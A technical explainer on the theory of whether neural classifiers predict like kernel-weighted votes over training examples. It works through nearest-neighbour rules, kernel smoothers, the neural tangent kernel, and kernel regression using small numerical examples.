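# Neural classifiers as kernel-weighted votes over training examples

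## Nearest neighbours, kernels and neural classifiers

A neural classifier is a neural network that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list. For one photograph it might assign 70% to "cat" and 30% to "dog". Engineers train the network on examples with known labels. After training, the network keeps only its parameters, and it computes the probabilities for a photograph without looking up any training images.

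Much older classification methods work almost entirely by lookup. They keep the training examples, find the ones most similar to the new input, and use their labels to classify it. When such a method outputs "70% cat", it means that cats make up 70% of the similar examples, or 70% of the total weight if closer examples count for more. Mathematical results about neural networks, especially very wide ones, suggest that they are more like these methods than they appear. A network's 70% might therefore also be a vote of training images, each weighted by its similarity to the new image. Whether it is depends largely on the exact definitions of "similarity" and "vote".

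### The nearest-neighbour rule

The k-nearest-neighbour rule measures the distance from a new input x to every training example, keeps the k closest, and gives each class the fraction of those k that carry its label. The class with the largest fraction wins. With two classes, and labels yᵢ equal to 1 for one class and 0 for the other, the estimated probability of the first class is an average:

p(x) = (1/k) × (sum of yᵢ over the k nearest examples)

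Changing k alone can change a nearest-neighbour classifier's prediction. Suppose three training points lie on a line, with the points at 0 and 1 in class A and the point at 3 in class B. A new input at 2.2 is at distances of 2.2, 1.2 and 0.8 from them, respectively. With k = 1, only the point at 3 counts, so class B gets probability 1. With k = 2, the classes tie. With k = 3, class B's probability drops to one third and class A wins.

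A small k makes the rule follow individual labels, including the wrong ones. A large k brings in examples too far away to be informative, and when k equals the size of the training set, the rule predicts the overall class proportions for every input. Chen and Shah (2018) quantify this trade-off in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*. To average out label noise, k must grow in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error in the estimated probability, so halving the error takes about four times as many neighbours. These neighbours must also be close enough to x that the true probability hardly changes over that distance, so increasing k usually requires collecting more data.

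Chen and Shah trace nearest-neighbour classification to the *Book of Optics* by Alhazen, who used it in the early 11th century to explain how people recognise what they see. His version used the single nearest neighbour and could reject an object too different from everything known. Fix and Hodges formalised the general rule in a 1951 technical report. In 1967 Cover and Hart proved that, given enough data, its error rate is at most twice the lowest rate any classifier could reach.

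With k = 1 the rule fits its training data perfectly, because every training point is its own nearest neighbour. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in *Nearest Neighbor Methods in Statistics and Data Mining* (2024) that if the best possible classifier errs 0.001% of the time, the one-neighbour rule will approach an error rate of no more than 0.002%. A model can therefore fit its training data perfectly and still predict new data well, and Shalizi adds that he and others should have been less surprised when deep networks did both. Other kinds of model can also fit their training data perfectly, so this resemblance between networks and the one-neighbour rule is only weak evidence about how networks arrive at their predictions.

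### Kernels and the kernel smoother

Under the nearest-neighbour rule an example either counts fully or doesn't count at all. A kernel allows for degrees. It is a function K(x, x′) that gives the similarity of two inputs as a number, and the most familiar one is the Gaussian kernel:

K(x, x′) = exp(−d² / 2s²)

Here d is the distance between the two inputs and s is the bandwidth, which sets how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar. Identical inputs have similarity 1. The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of one bandwidth, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three.

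The kernel smoother, or Nadaraya-Watson estimator, averages the training labels with these similarities as weights:

p(x) = Σ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

Both sums run over all the training examples. Dividing by the total similarity makes the weights add up to 1. If K is 1 inside some radius and 0 outside it, the formula reduces to a plain average over the examples within that radius. The smoother is therefore similar to the nearest-neighbour rule, except that its weights can decrease gradually instead of dropping to zero at a cutoff.

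For the new input at 2.2, with a bandwidth of 1, the smoother gives these weights:

| Training point | Class | Distance | Similarity | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 2.2 | 0.089 | 0.07 |
| 1 | A | 1.2 | 0.487 | 0.37 |
| 3 | B | 0.8 | 0.726 | 0.56 |

The similarities add up to 1.302. Class B gets 0.726 / 1.302, or about 0.56, and class A gets the remaining 0.44. Class B wins narrowly, although class A has twice as many points. A different bandwidth would change these shares.

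Chen and Shah describe this as weighted majority voting, in which each training point votes for its own label and the kernel sets how much the vote counts. In a kernel smoother, "70% cat" means that the cats in the training set account for 70% of the total similarity to the new photograph. Users can check the figure by listing the training images with their shares. Chen and Shah consider this an advantage of such methods, because looking at the neighbours behind a wrong prediction often reveals that the distance measure was a poor choice. The choice matters a lot for images, because two photographs of the same cat can differ in nearly every pixel. Practitioners sometimes get a better distance measure by comparing the numbers that a neural network computes from each image.

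With more than two classes, the labels are usually one-hot, meaning that each is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the true class. If the classes are cat, chicken and dog, a cat is (1, 0, 0) and a dog is (0, 0, 1). The smoother averages these lists position by position, which gives a probability for each class. If the classes were numbered 1, 2 and 3 instead, the average of a cat and a dog would be 2, the label for a chicken.

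Nadaraya, in *On Estimating Regression* (1964), and Watson, in *Smooth Regression Analysis* (1964), independently proposed the estimator for regression, where the aim is to estimate a quantity. It can be used for classification by treating the probability of a class as the quantity to estimate. Hastie and Loader (1993), in *Local Regression*, showed that the average is biased when the labels follow a trend and most of the nearby examples lie to one side of the new input, which happens most at the edge of the data. Their remedy was to fit a straight line through the neighbours instead of averaging them.

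### Kernel machines

A kernel machine is also a sum over training examples:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The formula does not divide by the total similarity, and it replaces the label yᵢ with a coefficient aᵢ. A fitting procedure chooses all the coefficients jointly, using all the training labels, and some may be negative, so showing that the result is still a vote requires a separate argument. Many versions add a constant b to the sum. *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning* (2009) defines kernel methods in general by this formula and contrasts it with a linear function. The kernel machine has one coefficient per training example, whereas the linear function has one per input feature, however much data there is.

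Prediction uses the similarities between training examples and new inputs. Fitting the coefficients jointly also requires the similarity between every pair of training examples, and the table of these pairwise values is called the Gram matrix. For the three points on the line, with a bandwidth of 1, it has 1 along the diagonal, 0.61 for the pair at 0 and 1, 0.14 for the pair at 1 and 3, and 0.01 for the pair at 0 and 3. The number of entries is the square of the number of training examples, so a million images would need a trillion entries. For a long time, this made kernel machines impractical for the largest data sets.

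Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, use a stricter definition of a kernel, which will matter for networks. K(x, x′) must equal the inner product of two lists of numbers, one computed from each input and called that input's features. The inner product is the sum of the products of matching entries. The Gaussian kernel meets this definition. Its lists are infinitely long, but the formula above gives their inner product without writing them out.

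The introductory example shows where negative coefficients come from. Its rule averages the feature lists of each class and assigns a new input to the class whose average is closer. In terms of the kernel, the score for class B is the average similarity to B's examples, minus the average similarity to A's examples, plus a constant that depends only on the training points. For the input at 2.2, the score is 0.73 − 0.29 − 0.10 = 0.34, which is positive, so the rule picks class B. The point at 3 has coefficient 1, and each of the two A points has coefficient −½. The minus sign is harmless here because it only means that similarity to an A example lowers the score for B. The coefficients in this rule follow from the class sizes alone, but joint fitting can produce less obvious ones.

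### What a neural classifier computes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units. In the standard design, a unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. These weights make up most of the network's parameters. A layer's width is its number of units. The last layer has one unit per class, and the raw score it gives for a class is that class's logit.

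Logits can be negative and needn't add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zₖ)

where zⱼ is the logit of class j and the sum runs over all the classes. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through an image with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The probabilities come out at 21%, 69% and 10%. Only differences between logits matter. Chicken's logit is 1.2 above cat's, which makes chicken e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as probable, and adding 100 to all three logits would change nothing. In a choice between cat and dog, "70% cat" means that the cat logit is about 0.85 higher than the dog logit. That is the whole of what the number means inside the network, and training images don't appear in it.

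They do appear in the training. The standard training method, gradient descent, starts from random parameters and reduces a loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions are. For classifiers the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true label. If the image shows a chicken, the loss is 0.37; if it shows a dog, the loss is 2.30. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change, and the method repeatedly takes a small step the opposite way. With softmax and this loss, the gradient with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label. For the chicken image that is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10), so a step pushes the chicken logit up and the other two down. But the step changes the parameters, which all inputs share, so training on one photograph of a chicken also changes the logits for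 other photographs, some much more than others.

Softmax also appears in the kernel smoother. As Dive into Deep Learning's *Attention Pooling* shows, a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 1 gives weights equal to the softmax of minus half the squared distances. For the three points on the line, those inputs are −2.42, −0.72 and −0.32, and softmax returns the shares 0.07, 0.37 and 0.56 from the table. The smoother applies softmax across training examples, whereas a neural classifier applies it across classes, so their shared use of softmax doesn't show that neural classifiers are smoothers.

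Domingos (2020) gives a more serious reason to connect the two in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. He argued that when the steps of gradient descent are small enough, the trained network's output is close to a kernel sum over the training examples, whatever the network's architecture. Two inputs are similar under his kernel if changes to the parameters during training affected the network's outputs for both in similar ways. On this view, the trained network still looks up its training examples. Its parameters store them all as a "superposition", and a single pass through the network compares the new input with every one of them.

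If Domingos is right, each training image has a definite weight in the 70%. But his formula is a kernel machine, not a smoother, so the weights need not be positive or add up to 1. He notes that, unlike in an ordinary kernel machine, the coefficients also depend on the new input. For very wide networks trained under certain conditions, a simpler formula holds, with a kernel that stays nearly fixed throughout training.

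## How a very wide network comes to predict with a kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that when a network's layers become infinitely wide, training it by gradient descent amounts to fitting a kernel machine whose kernel stays fixed throughout. A network is nearly linear in its parameters as long as they stay close to their starting values, and great width keeps them close. The network's outputs then follow a linear differential equation, whose solution gives the kernel machine. Each of these steps needs its own conditions, which practical networks often don't meet.

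To keep the formulas short, this section uses a network with a single output f(x), trained on labels of 0 and 1 with the squared loss, ½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². The output can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. According to Jacot and colleagues, when there are several classes, the outputs of an infinitely wide network behave like separately trained networks that share one kernel.

### Close to its start, a network is linear in its parameters

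Let θ be the list of all the network's parameters and θ₀ their random starting values. For parameters near θ₀, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) is the gradient of the output, with one entry per parameter giving the rate at which the output at x changes as that parameter changes. The dot is an inner product. The right-hand side is the linearised network. It is linear in the parameters but can still be nonlinear in x, because the gradient depends nonlinearly on x. The entries of the gradient serve as features of x, and training adjusts one weight per feature.

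Almost any smooth model has such an approximation, so the first step is not specific to networks. The approximation error grows roughly with the square of the distance from θ₀. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, point out that a model and its linearised version always follow similar paths at the beginning of training. They call the less expected case, where the paths stay close until training stops, "lazy training"; it is also known as the kernel regime. If the parameters move far from θ₀, the linearised network describes only the first part of training, and the conclusions below do not follow for the trained network.

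### The tangent kernel of a four-unit network

The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is the inner product of the output's gradients at two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

Computed from an actual finite network, it is the empirical NTK. A small example shows why it measures similarity. Sutherland (2024), in *Neural Tangent Kernels*, a set of lecture notes, uses a two-layer network of the form

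f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x)

with N hidden units. Unit j has a weight vector wⱼ and an output weight aⱼ, which is +1 or −1. Training changes only the wⱼ. For the nonlinear function σ, take the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A unit is "on" for an input if its weighted sum is positive.

Let N = 4, so 1/√N is ½. The weight vectors are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the output weights are +1, −1, +1 and −1. For the input P = (0.8, 0.6), the weighted sums are 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. The first two units are on, and the output is ½ × (1.4 − 0.2) = 0.6.

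If a unit is on, the gradient of the output with respect to its weight vector is ½aⱼ times the input. If the unit is off, the gradient is zero. A unit that is on for both x and x′ therefore adds ¼(x · x′) to the inner product, since aⱼ² = 1, and every other unit adds nothing. The kernel of this network is

K(x, x′) = (x · x′) × (share of units that are on for both inputs)

Now train on P for one step, with label 1 and a learning rate of 0.5. The output is 0.4 too low. Gradient descent adds (0.08, 0.06) to the first weight vector, subtracts the same amount from the second and leaves the others alone. The output at P rises from 0.6 to 0.7. The outputs at other inputs change as well, although the step did not use them:

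| Input | Angle to P | Units on for both | Change in output | NTK with P, four units | NTK with P, infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = (0.8, 0.6) | 0° | 2 of 4 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Q = (0.6, 0.8) | 16° | 1 of 4 | 0.048 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| R = (1, 0) | 37° | 2 of 4 | 0.080 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| S = (−0.6, 0.8) | 90° | 1 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every change equals the learning rate times the error of 0.4 times the four-unit NTK. This follows from the general form of a training step. A step on the example xᵢ changes the parameters by −h(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ), where h is the learning rate. To first order, the output at x then changes by the inner product of this parameter change with ∇f(x), which is −h(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)K(x, xᵢ). So the NTK measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. Two inputs are similar in this sense if the same parameters affect both outputs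 in the same direction.

With only four units, the kernel is crude: Q lies closer to P than R does, but gets a lower value because it shares only one active unit with P. As more random units are added, the fraction active for both inputs converges to a probability. For Gaussian weights, Sutherland derives this probability as (180° − angle)/360°. Using it gives the values in the last column, where Q ranks above R. The kernel can also be negative. Two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 120° have an NTK of −0.08, so raising the output at one slightly lowers it at the other.

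If training also changes the output weights, each unit contributes a second term, the product of its outputs at the two inputs. For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues build the kernel layer by layer. Each added layer multiplies the previous kernel by the average product of the units' slopes at the two inputs, which accounts for training the lower layers. It then adds the average product of the units' outputs, which accounts for training the last layer.

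### Width keeps the kernel fixed

The four-unit network also shows how the linear approximation fails. With a learning rate of 1.5 instead of 0.5, the linearised network's output at P would be 0.90 after one step. The real output is 0.85, because the second unit switches off during the step. This also halves K(P, P), from 0.50 to 0.25. In a network of 10,000 units, one unit switching off would lower K(P, P) by only 0.0001.

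Width also helps by reducing how far each unit has to move. Suppose training moves every weight vector by about 1/√N. Each unit then changes the output by about 1/√N × 1/√N = 1/N. The N changes add up to about 1, which is enough to take an output from 0 to a label of 1. The error of the linear approximation is only about 1/√N × (1/√N)² for each unit, or about 1/√N summed over all N units. As the network widens, each unit's movement and the total approximation error shrink toward zero, while the total change in the output stays about the same.

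Sutherland's bound quantifies this for smooth nonlinear functions. The gap between the network and its linearised version is at most β/(2√N) times the squared length of the input times the squared distance the parameters have moved. Here β limits how quickly the slope of σ can change. For tanh, a common S-shaped choice, β is at most 1. If the input has length 1 and the parameters have moved a distance of 1, the gap is at most 0.05 with 100 units and 0.005 with 10,000. The ReLU has a kink at zero, and its corresponding bound falls only as N to the power −1/6, so halving it takes 64 times as many units. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) gives a similar result for deeper smooth networks with a linear last layer, in which the output's second derivative shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width.

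Jacot and colleagues proved that, as a randomly initialised network becomes infinitely wide, its NTK before training approaches a fixed kernel, which depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the initial parameters. The NTK converges because it is an average over random units, and such averages vary less as the number of units grows. They also proved that the NTK stays at that limit during training, assuming a smooth nonlinear function, a finite training time and layers that become infinitely wide one after another. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) lets all the layers widen together and puts no limit on training time.

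A proof that the kernel stays nearly constant must avoid circular reasoning. The kernel changes little only if the parameters move little, and they move little only if the training error falls quickly, which in turn depends on the kernel changing little. To avoid the circularity, one can assume that the parameters eventually leave a small region around θ₀ and consider the first moment they do. Until then the kernel is nearly constant, so the error falls exponentially and the parameters travel too short a distance to reach the edge of the region, which contradicts the assumption. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, wrote this argument in the proof-checking language Lean for two-layer tanh networks, and Lean verified every step.

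Measurements match the theory. Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden ReLU layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the first and last layers' weights fell as 1/√n, where n is the width, and the change in the NTK fell faster, close to 1/n. Jacot and colleagues compared networks of widths 500 and 10,000. After 200 steps, the NTK had visibly grown in the narrower networks but hardly changed in the wider ones.

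At finite width the kernel always drifts a little, and the theorems only limit how much. More fundamentally, the result depends on the factor 1/√N in front of the sum. If the factor is 1/N instead, then by the same reasoning each unit must move by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, and the kernel changes however wide the network is. Chizat and colleagues show that a two-layer network becomes lazy if the product of its scaling factor and its number of units grows without limit. This product is √N when the factor is 1/√N, but stays at 1 when the factor is 1/N. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) also emphasizes that infinite width doesn't force lazy training, and that other infinite-width limits can outperform the lazy one.

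Width isn't strictly necessary either. Chizat and colleagues take an arbitrary smooth model whose output starts at zero and multiply that output by a large number α. Tiny parameter changes are then enough to fit the labels, so the model stays close to its linearised version. This approximation holds when the model's slope with respect to its parameters barely changes while the loss falls, and wide networks under the 1/√N scaling are one such case.

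Practitioners mostly leave out the 1/√N factors and draw smaller initial weights to compensate. The network can represent the same functions, but its gradients have a different size. Lee and colleagues show that the result still holds if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but it isn't guaranteed without that adjustment.

### The outputs follow a linear equation

Imagine gradient descent with infinitely small steps, known as gradient flow. The parameters then change continuously, at a rate of

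dθ/dt = −h Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)

The sum runs over the training examples, and each term is the gradient of that example's squared loss. By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dθ/dt, which is

df(x)/dt = −h Σ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

This is the four-unit calculation summed over all the examples and spread over time. Each training example moves the output at x in proportion to its current error and its similarity to x, so an example that the network already fits does not move the output.

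The equation is exact at every width. In a narrow network, though, K changes along with the parameters, and the equation can't be solved without following them. If width keeps K fixed, the parameters drop out. Write u for the list of outputs at the n training inputs, y for the list of labels and K without arguments for the Gram matrix. Then

du/dt = −hK(u − y)

*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) also starts from this equation, which is linear because the rate of change is a fixed matrix times the current errors.

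The equation for how the predictions change during training is linear under the squared loss, because each example pushes the predictions in proportion to its error. With the usual classification loss, the outputs pass through softmax before the error is computed, so the equation is no longer linear and Lee and colleagues have to solve it numerically.

The result also depends on the learning rate h, since real training takes steps of finite size. With a single training example, each step multiplies the error by 1 − hK, where K is the kernel between that example and itself. If hK is greater than 2, each step overshoots the label by more than the previous error, so the errors grow. For many examples, Lee and colleagues prove that a wide network stays close to its linearised version if h is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the infinite-width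 Gram matrix. The eigenvalues are the factors by which the matrix stretches a list of errors along its principal directions. The theorem does not cover learning rates above this threshold, however wide the network is.

### The solution ends in kernel regression

For one training example, the equation says that the error shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, so it decays as exp(−hKt). For n examples the same formula holds with a matrix in the exponent:

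u(t) − y = exp(−hKt) (f₀(X) − y)

where f₀(X) is the list of outputs at the training inputs before training. To get the output at a new input x, put these errors into the equation for df(x)/dt and add up the changes from time 0 to t. The integral of exp(−hKs) over that period is (hK)⁻¹(I − exp(−hKt)). The h in front of the sum cancels, leaving

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − exp(−hKt)) (y − f₀(X))

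| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f_t(x) | output at x after training for time t |
| f₀(x), f₀(X) | outputs before training, at x and at the n training inputs |
| y | the n training labels |
| K(x, X) | the n similarities between x and the training inputs |
| K, K⁻¹ | the Gram matrix of the training inputs and its inverse |
| I | the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere |
| h | the learning rate |
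| exp(−hKt) | the matrix that turns the errors at the start into the errors left at time t |

Reading from the right, y − f₀(X) is what the network has to learn. The next factor keeps the part it has learned by time t. K⁻¹ turns that part into one coefficient per training example, and K(x, X) adds up the coefficients according to their similarity to x. As t grows, exp(−hKt) vanishes. If the network's output started at zero everywhere, what remains is

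f(x) = K(x, X) K⁻¹ y

This is kernel regression, a kernel machine with coefficients a = K⁻¹y. It returns the labels exactly at the training inputs.

For example, suppose we train on P with label 1 and R with label 0, using the infinite-width kernel from the table and a learning rate of 1. The Gram matrix has 0.50 on the diagonal and 0.32 elsewhere. The new input, Q, has a similarity of 0.44 to P and 0.21 to R.

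| Time | Output at P (label 1) | Output at R (label 0) | Output at Q (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 1.01 |

The output for R starts at its correct value of zero, but training first raises it to 0.25 because R resembles P, and fitting P raises both outputs. This rise comes first because the Gram matrix has an eigenvalue of 0.82 for raising both outputs together and 0.18 for moving them apart, so the network learns what the two examples share about 4.5 times as fast as what distinguishes them. The final coefficients are 3.36 for P and −2.14 for R. Although R's label is zero, joint fitting gives it a negative coefficient to cancel P's effect on its output, which casts some doubt on calling the result a vote.

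In real data the eigenvalues can differ much more. For 512 images of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found a largest eigenvalue of 0.0457, followed by 0.00108 and 0.00078. They see this as a reason to stop training early, since the slowest directions tend to be the noisiest.

The formula uses K⁻¹, which exists only if the smallest eigenvalue of K is greater than zero. That eigenvalue is zero if the same image appears twice in the training set. If the two copies have different labels, no function can fit both. According to Zhu, the eigenvalue is positive for tanh and ReLU networks without bias terms if the initial weights are Gaussian and no two training inputs lie on the same line through the origin. A tiny positive eigenvalue satisfies the theorem but makes training slow and greatly increases the width that the proofs require.

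### The random initial function

A network starts with random parameters, so it computes some function f₀ before training. For the two-layer network, f₀(x) is a sum of N random terms, each about 1/√N in size. By the central limit theorem, this sum approaches a Gaussian random number whose spread doesn't depend on N. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) traces this result to Radford Neal, who showed in 1996 that a wide random network with one hidden layer behaves like a draw from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

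Some explanations leave f₀ out. In the comments under *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, an explainer from 2022, one reply suggests that it equals zero at infinite width. Only its average over random initialisations is zero. An individual network keeps its own f₀ however wide it is, and training doesn't fully remove it. Regrouping the formula for the end of training gives

f(x) = K(x, X) K⁻¹ y + [f₀(x) − K(x, X) K⁻¹ f₀(X)]

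The bracket contains the initial function minus the kernel machine's reconstruction of it from its values at the training inputs. The reconstruction is exact at the training inputs, so the bracket is zero there, but elsewhere there is a remainder. Suppose the network in the example started with outputs of 0.3 at P, −0.2 at R and 0.4 at Q. The reconstruction at Q is 0.35, so the trained network's output there is 0.05 higher than the table gives. A second network with different random parameters would have a different remainder. For inputs that resemble none of the training data, the reconstruction is close to zero and nearly all of f₀ remains.

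Averaging over many networks removes the remainder. At infinite width every network has the same K, and the bracket depends on the random start only through f₀(x) and f₀(X). Both average to zero over initialisations, and the bracket is linear in them, so it also averages to zero. The average prediction is therefore exactly K(x, X)K⁻¹y. Averaging n independently initialised networks divides the typical remainder by √n, so a hundred networks reduce it to a tenth. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units on 128 examples, and both the mean and the variance of their outputs followed the predicted curves throughout training. At finite width the kernels differ slightly from one network to the next, so the average only approximates kernel regression.

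Other methods remove or shrink f₀ in a single network. Zhu's theorem uses a paired start, in which every hidden unit has an exact copy with the opposite output weight, so the two cancel and the network outputs zero everywhere until training separates them. Arora and colleagues multiply the output by a small constant, which shrinks f₀ and leaves the final kernel regression unchanged.

### What the theorems promise at finite width

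Jacot's result concerns a limit that no real network reaches, but Arora and colleagues proved a version for finite networks. They take a fully connected ReLU network whose hidden layers all have the same width, multiply its output by a small constant, and train it to convergence by gradient flow on the squared loss. For any chosen ε and δ, and any test input of length 1, the network's prediction differs from that of kernel regression with the NTK by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random initialization. The width has to exceed a polynomial in the depth, the number of training examples, 1/ε, 1/λ_min and the logarithm of 1/δ. The guarantee covers one test input at a time, but it extends to a large finite test set with little extra width, because the required width depends on δ only through that logarithm.

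Zhu calculated how large such a polynomial can be. His theorem guarantees that a wide enough two-layer tanh network stays in the kernel regime and that its training error decays exponentially. For 16 training points in 8 dimensions, with a failure probability of 1%, the sufficient width is at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ units. For 32 points in 16 dimensions it is at least 10¹⁶. Both are far wider than any network people train. This sufficient width grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of examples divided by the fourth power of the smallest eigenvalue, so halving that eigenvalue multiplies the width by 16.

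These widths are sufficient but probably much larger than necessary, because experiments find close agreement in much narrower networks. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a regression test in which the gap between the networks and infinite-width kernel training shrank with each increase in width from 64 to 512. Jacot and colleagues fitted networks to four points on a circle and found that even at a width of 50, the spread of the trained functions was close to the infinite-width prediction, but four points are an easy test. Lee and colleagues found that the gap between a network and its linearised version grew as they increased the number of training images from 32 to 4,096, so a width that is ample for a hundred images may be too small for several thousand.

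## When the kernel formula is a vote and when it is not

If a very wide network's output starts at zero, its prediction after training is f(x) = K(x, X)K⁻¹y. A kernel smoother would divide K(x, X)y by the total similarity, but this formula uses the inverse Gram matrix K⁻¹ instead. An example can therefore count against its own class, and the class outputs need not add up to 1, so the prediction is not necessarily a vote. It is close to a vote when K⁻¹ has little effect, which happens early in training, under a heavy penalty on parameter changes, or when the training examples barely resemble each other.

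### The three-point example again

In the earlier example, with class A at 0 and 1 and class B at 3, a smoother with bandwidth 1 gave class B 0.56 and class A 0.44 for the new input at 2.2. Kernel regression with the same kernel uses one output per class, with label 1 for the class's own points and 0 for the others. Multiplying each list of labels by K⁻¹ gives the coefficients:

| Training point | Class | Smoother's share | Coefficient for A | Coefficient for B | Weight of the point's label |
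|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0.07 | 0.612 | 0.115 | −0.25 |
| 1 | A | 0.37 | 0.642 | −0.209 | 0.55 |
| 3 | B | 0.56 | −0.094 | 1.027 | 0.65 |

With the similarities from that example, the output for B is 0.115 × 0.089 − 0.209 × 0.487 + 1.027 × 0.726 = 0.65, and the output for A is 0.30. The point at 1 has a negative coefficient for B because its contribution cancels the effect of the point at 3.

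The last column regroups the same sum by label. If we write w(x) for K(x, X)K⁻¹, the prediction is f(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) yᵢ. *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) defines a linear smoother as any rule of this form, which is a much wider class than the kernel smoother because the weights can be negative. Here the label of the point at 0 has weight −0.25. If that point were relabelled from A to B, the output for A would rise to 0.55 and the output for B would fall to 0.40. Class A would then win because it had lost an example, which can't happen in a vote.

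The negative weight arises because K⁻¹ corrects for similarity between training examples. The weights have to reproduce the new input's similarity to every training point. For the point at 0, the points at 1 and 3 contribute 0.61 × 0.55 + 0.01 × 0.65 = 0.34, but the actual similarity is 0.09, so the point at 0 gets a weight of 0.09 − 0.34 = −0.25.

The same mechanism corrects for redundant examples. Suppose the data set contains the point at 1 twice. The smoother counts both copies, so class A's share rises from 0.44 to 0.59 and A wins. The Gram matrix no longer has an inverse, but gradient descent from zero still converges to the same function as before, because fitting one copy fits the other. Kernel regression's outputs therefore stay at 0.65 for B and 0.30 for A. A thousand near-identical photographs of one cat could dominate a smoother's vote, but K⁻¹ largely prevents this in kernel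 regression.

The outputs at 2.2 add up to 0.95. At 4.5, to the right of all the data, they are 0.33 for B and −0.03 for A. Dividing each output by their sum would give class B a "probability" of 110%, so rescaling doesn't turn the result into a vote.

Some kernels produce no negative weights. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) considers inputs on a line and the Laplace kernel, which decreases exponentially with distance. As the kernel's bandwidth grows, kernel regression turns into straight-line interpolation between neighbouring training points. At the input 2.2, interpolation gives a weight of 0.4 to the point at 1, 0.6 to the point at 3 and 0 to the point at 0. These weights form a genuine vote, although the Gram matrix is far from diagonal.

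### When the inverse drops out

If the coefficients are proportional to the labels, each class's output is proportional to the total similarity between x and that class's training examples. Dividing each output by the sum over classes then gives exactly the kernel smoother, as long as the kernel is never negative.

One way to get such coefficients is to stop training very early. After time t, the coefficients are K⁻¹(I − exp(−hKt))y, and for small t the factor in brackets is close to hKt. K⁻¹ and K cancel, leaving

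f_t(x) ≈ ht K(x, X) y

In the three-point example, class B's share of the two outputs is 0.56 at the very start, 0.57 at ht = 0.1 and 0.69 at the end of training. The result holds for narrow networks too, because any smooth network stays close to its linearised version at first. It also holds for losses other than the squared loss. *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning* (Eilers, Memmesheimer and Goedeke, 2024) gives the training equation for a general loss, with the gradient of the loss in place of the errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. With softmax and logits that start at zero, each logit becomes ht times the class's total similarity, minus a term that is the same for every class, so the classes rank in the same order as in the smoother's vote.

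But a network at this stage has learned very little. Its outputs at the training inputs are still near zero, and a nonzero initial function f₀ outweighs the vote. The approximation also fails once ht times the largest eigenvalue of K is no longer small. If the typical similarity between examples is c, that eigenvalue is about c times the number of examples, so more data makes the voting phase shorter.

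Ridge regularisation has a similar effect. It penalises the squared distance of the parameters from their starting values, with strength λ. For a linearised network, the penalty replaces K⁻¹ with (K + λI)⁻¹. If λ is much larger than every eigenvalue of K, this matrix is close to I/λ and the prediction is close to K(x, X)y/λ. With λ = 10 in the three-point example, the outputs are 0.065 for B and 0.049 for A, so B's share is 0.57. However, the network again hardly fits its training labels.

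If each training example is similar only to itself, the Gram matrix K is close to a multiple of the identity, and so is its inverse. The network can then fit every training label and still predict by a vote, using total similarity. A Gaussian kernel with a narrow enough bandwidth gives such a matrix. The off-diagonal entries must be small in total, though, not just individually. With a million images and a similarity of 0.001 between every pair, they add up to about 1,000 in each row, against 1 on the diagonal.

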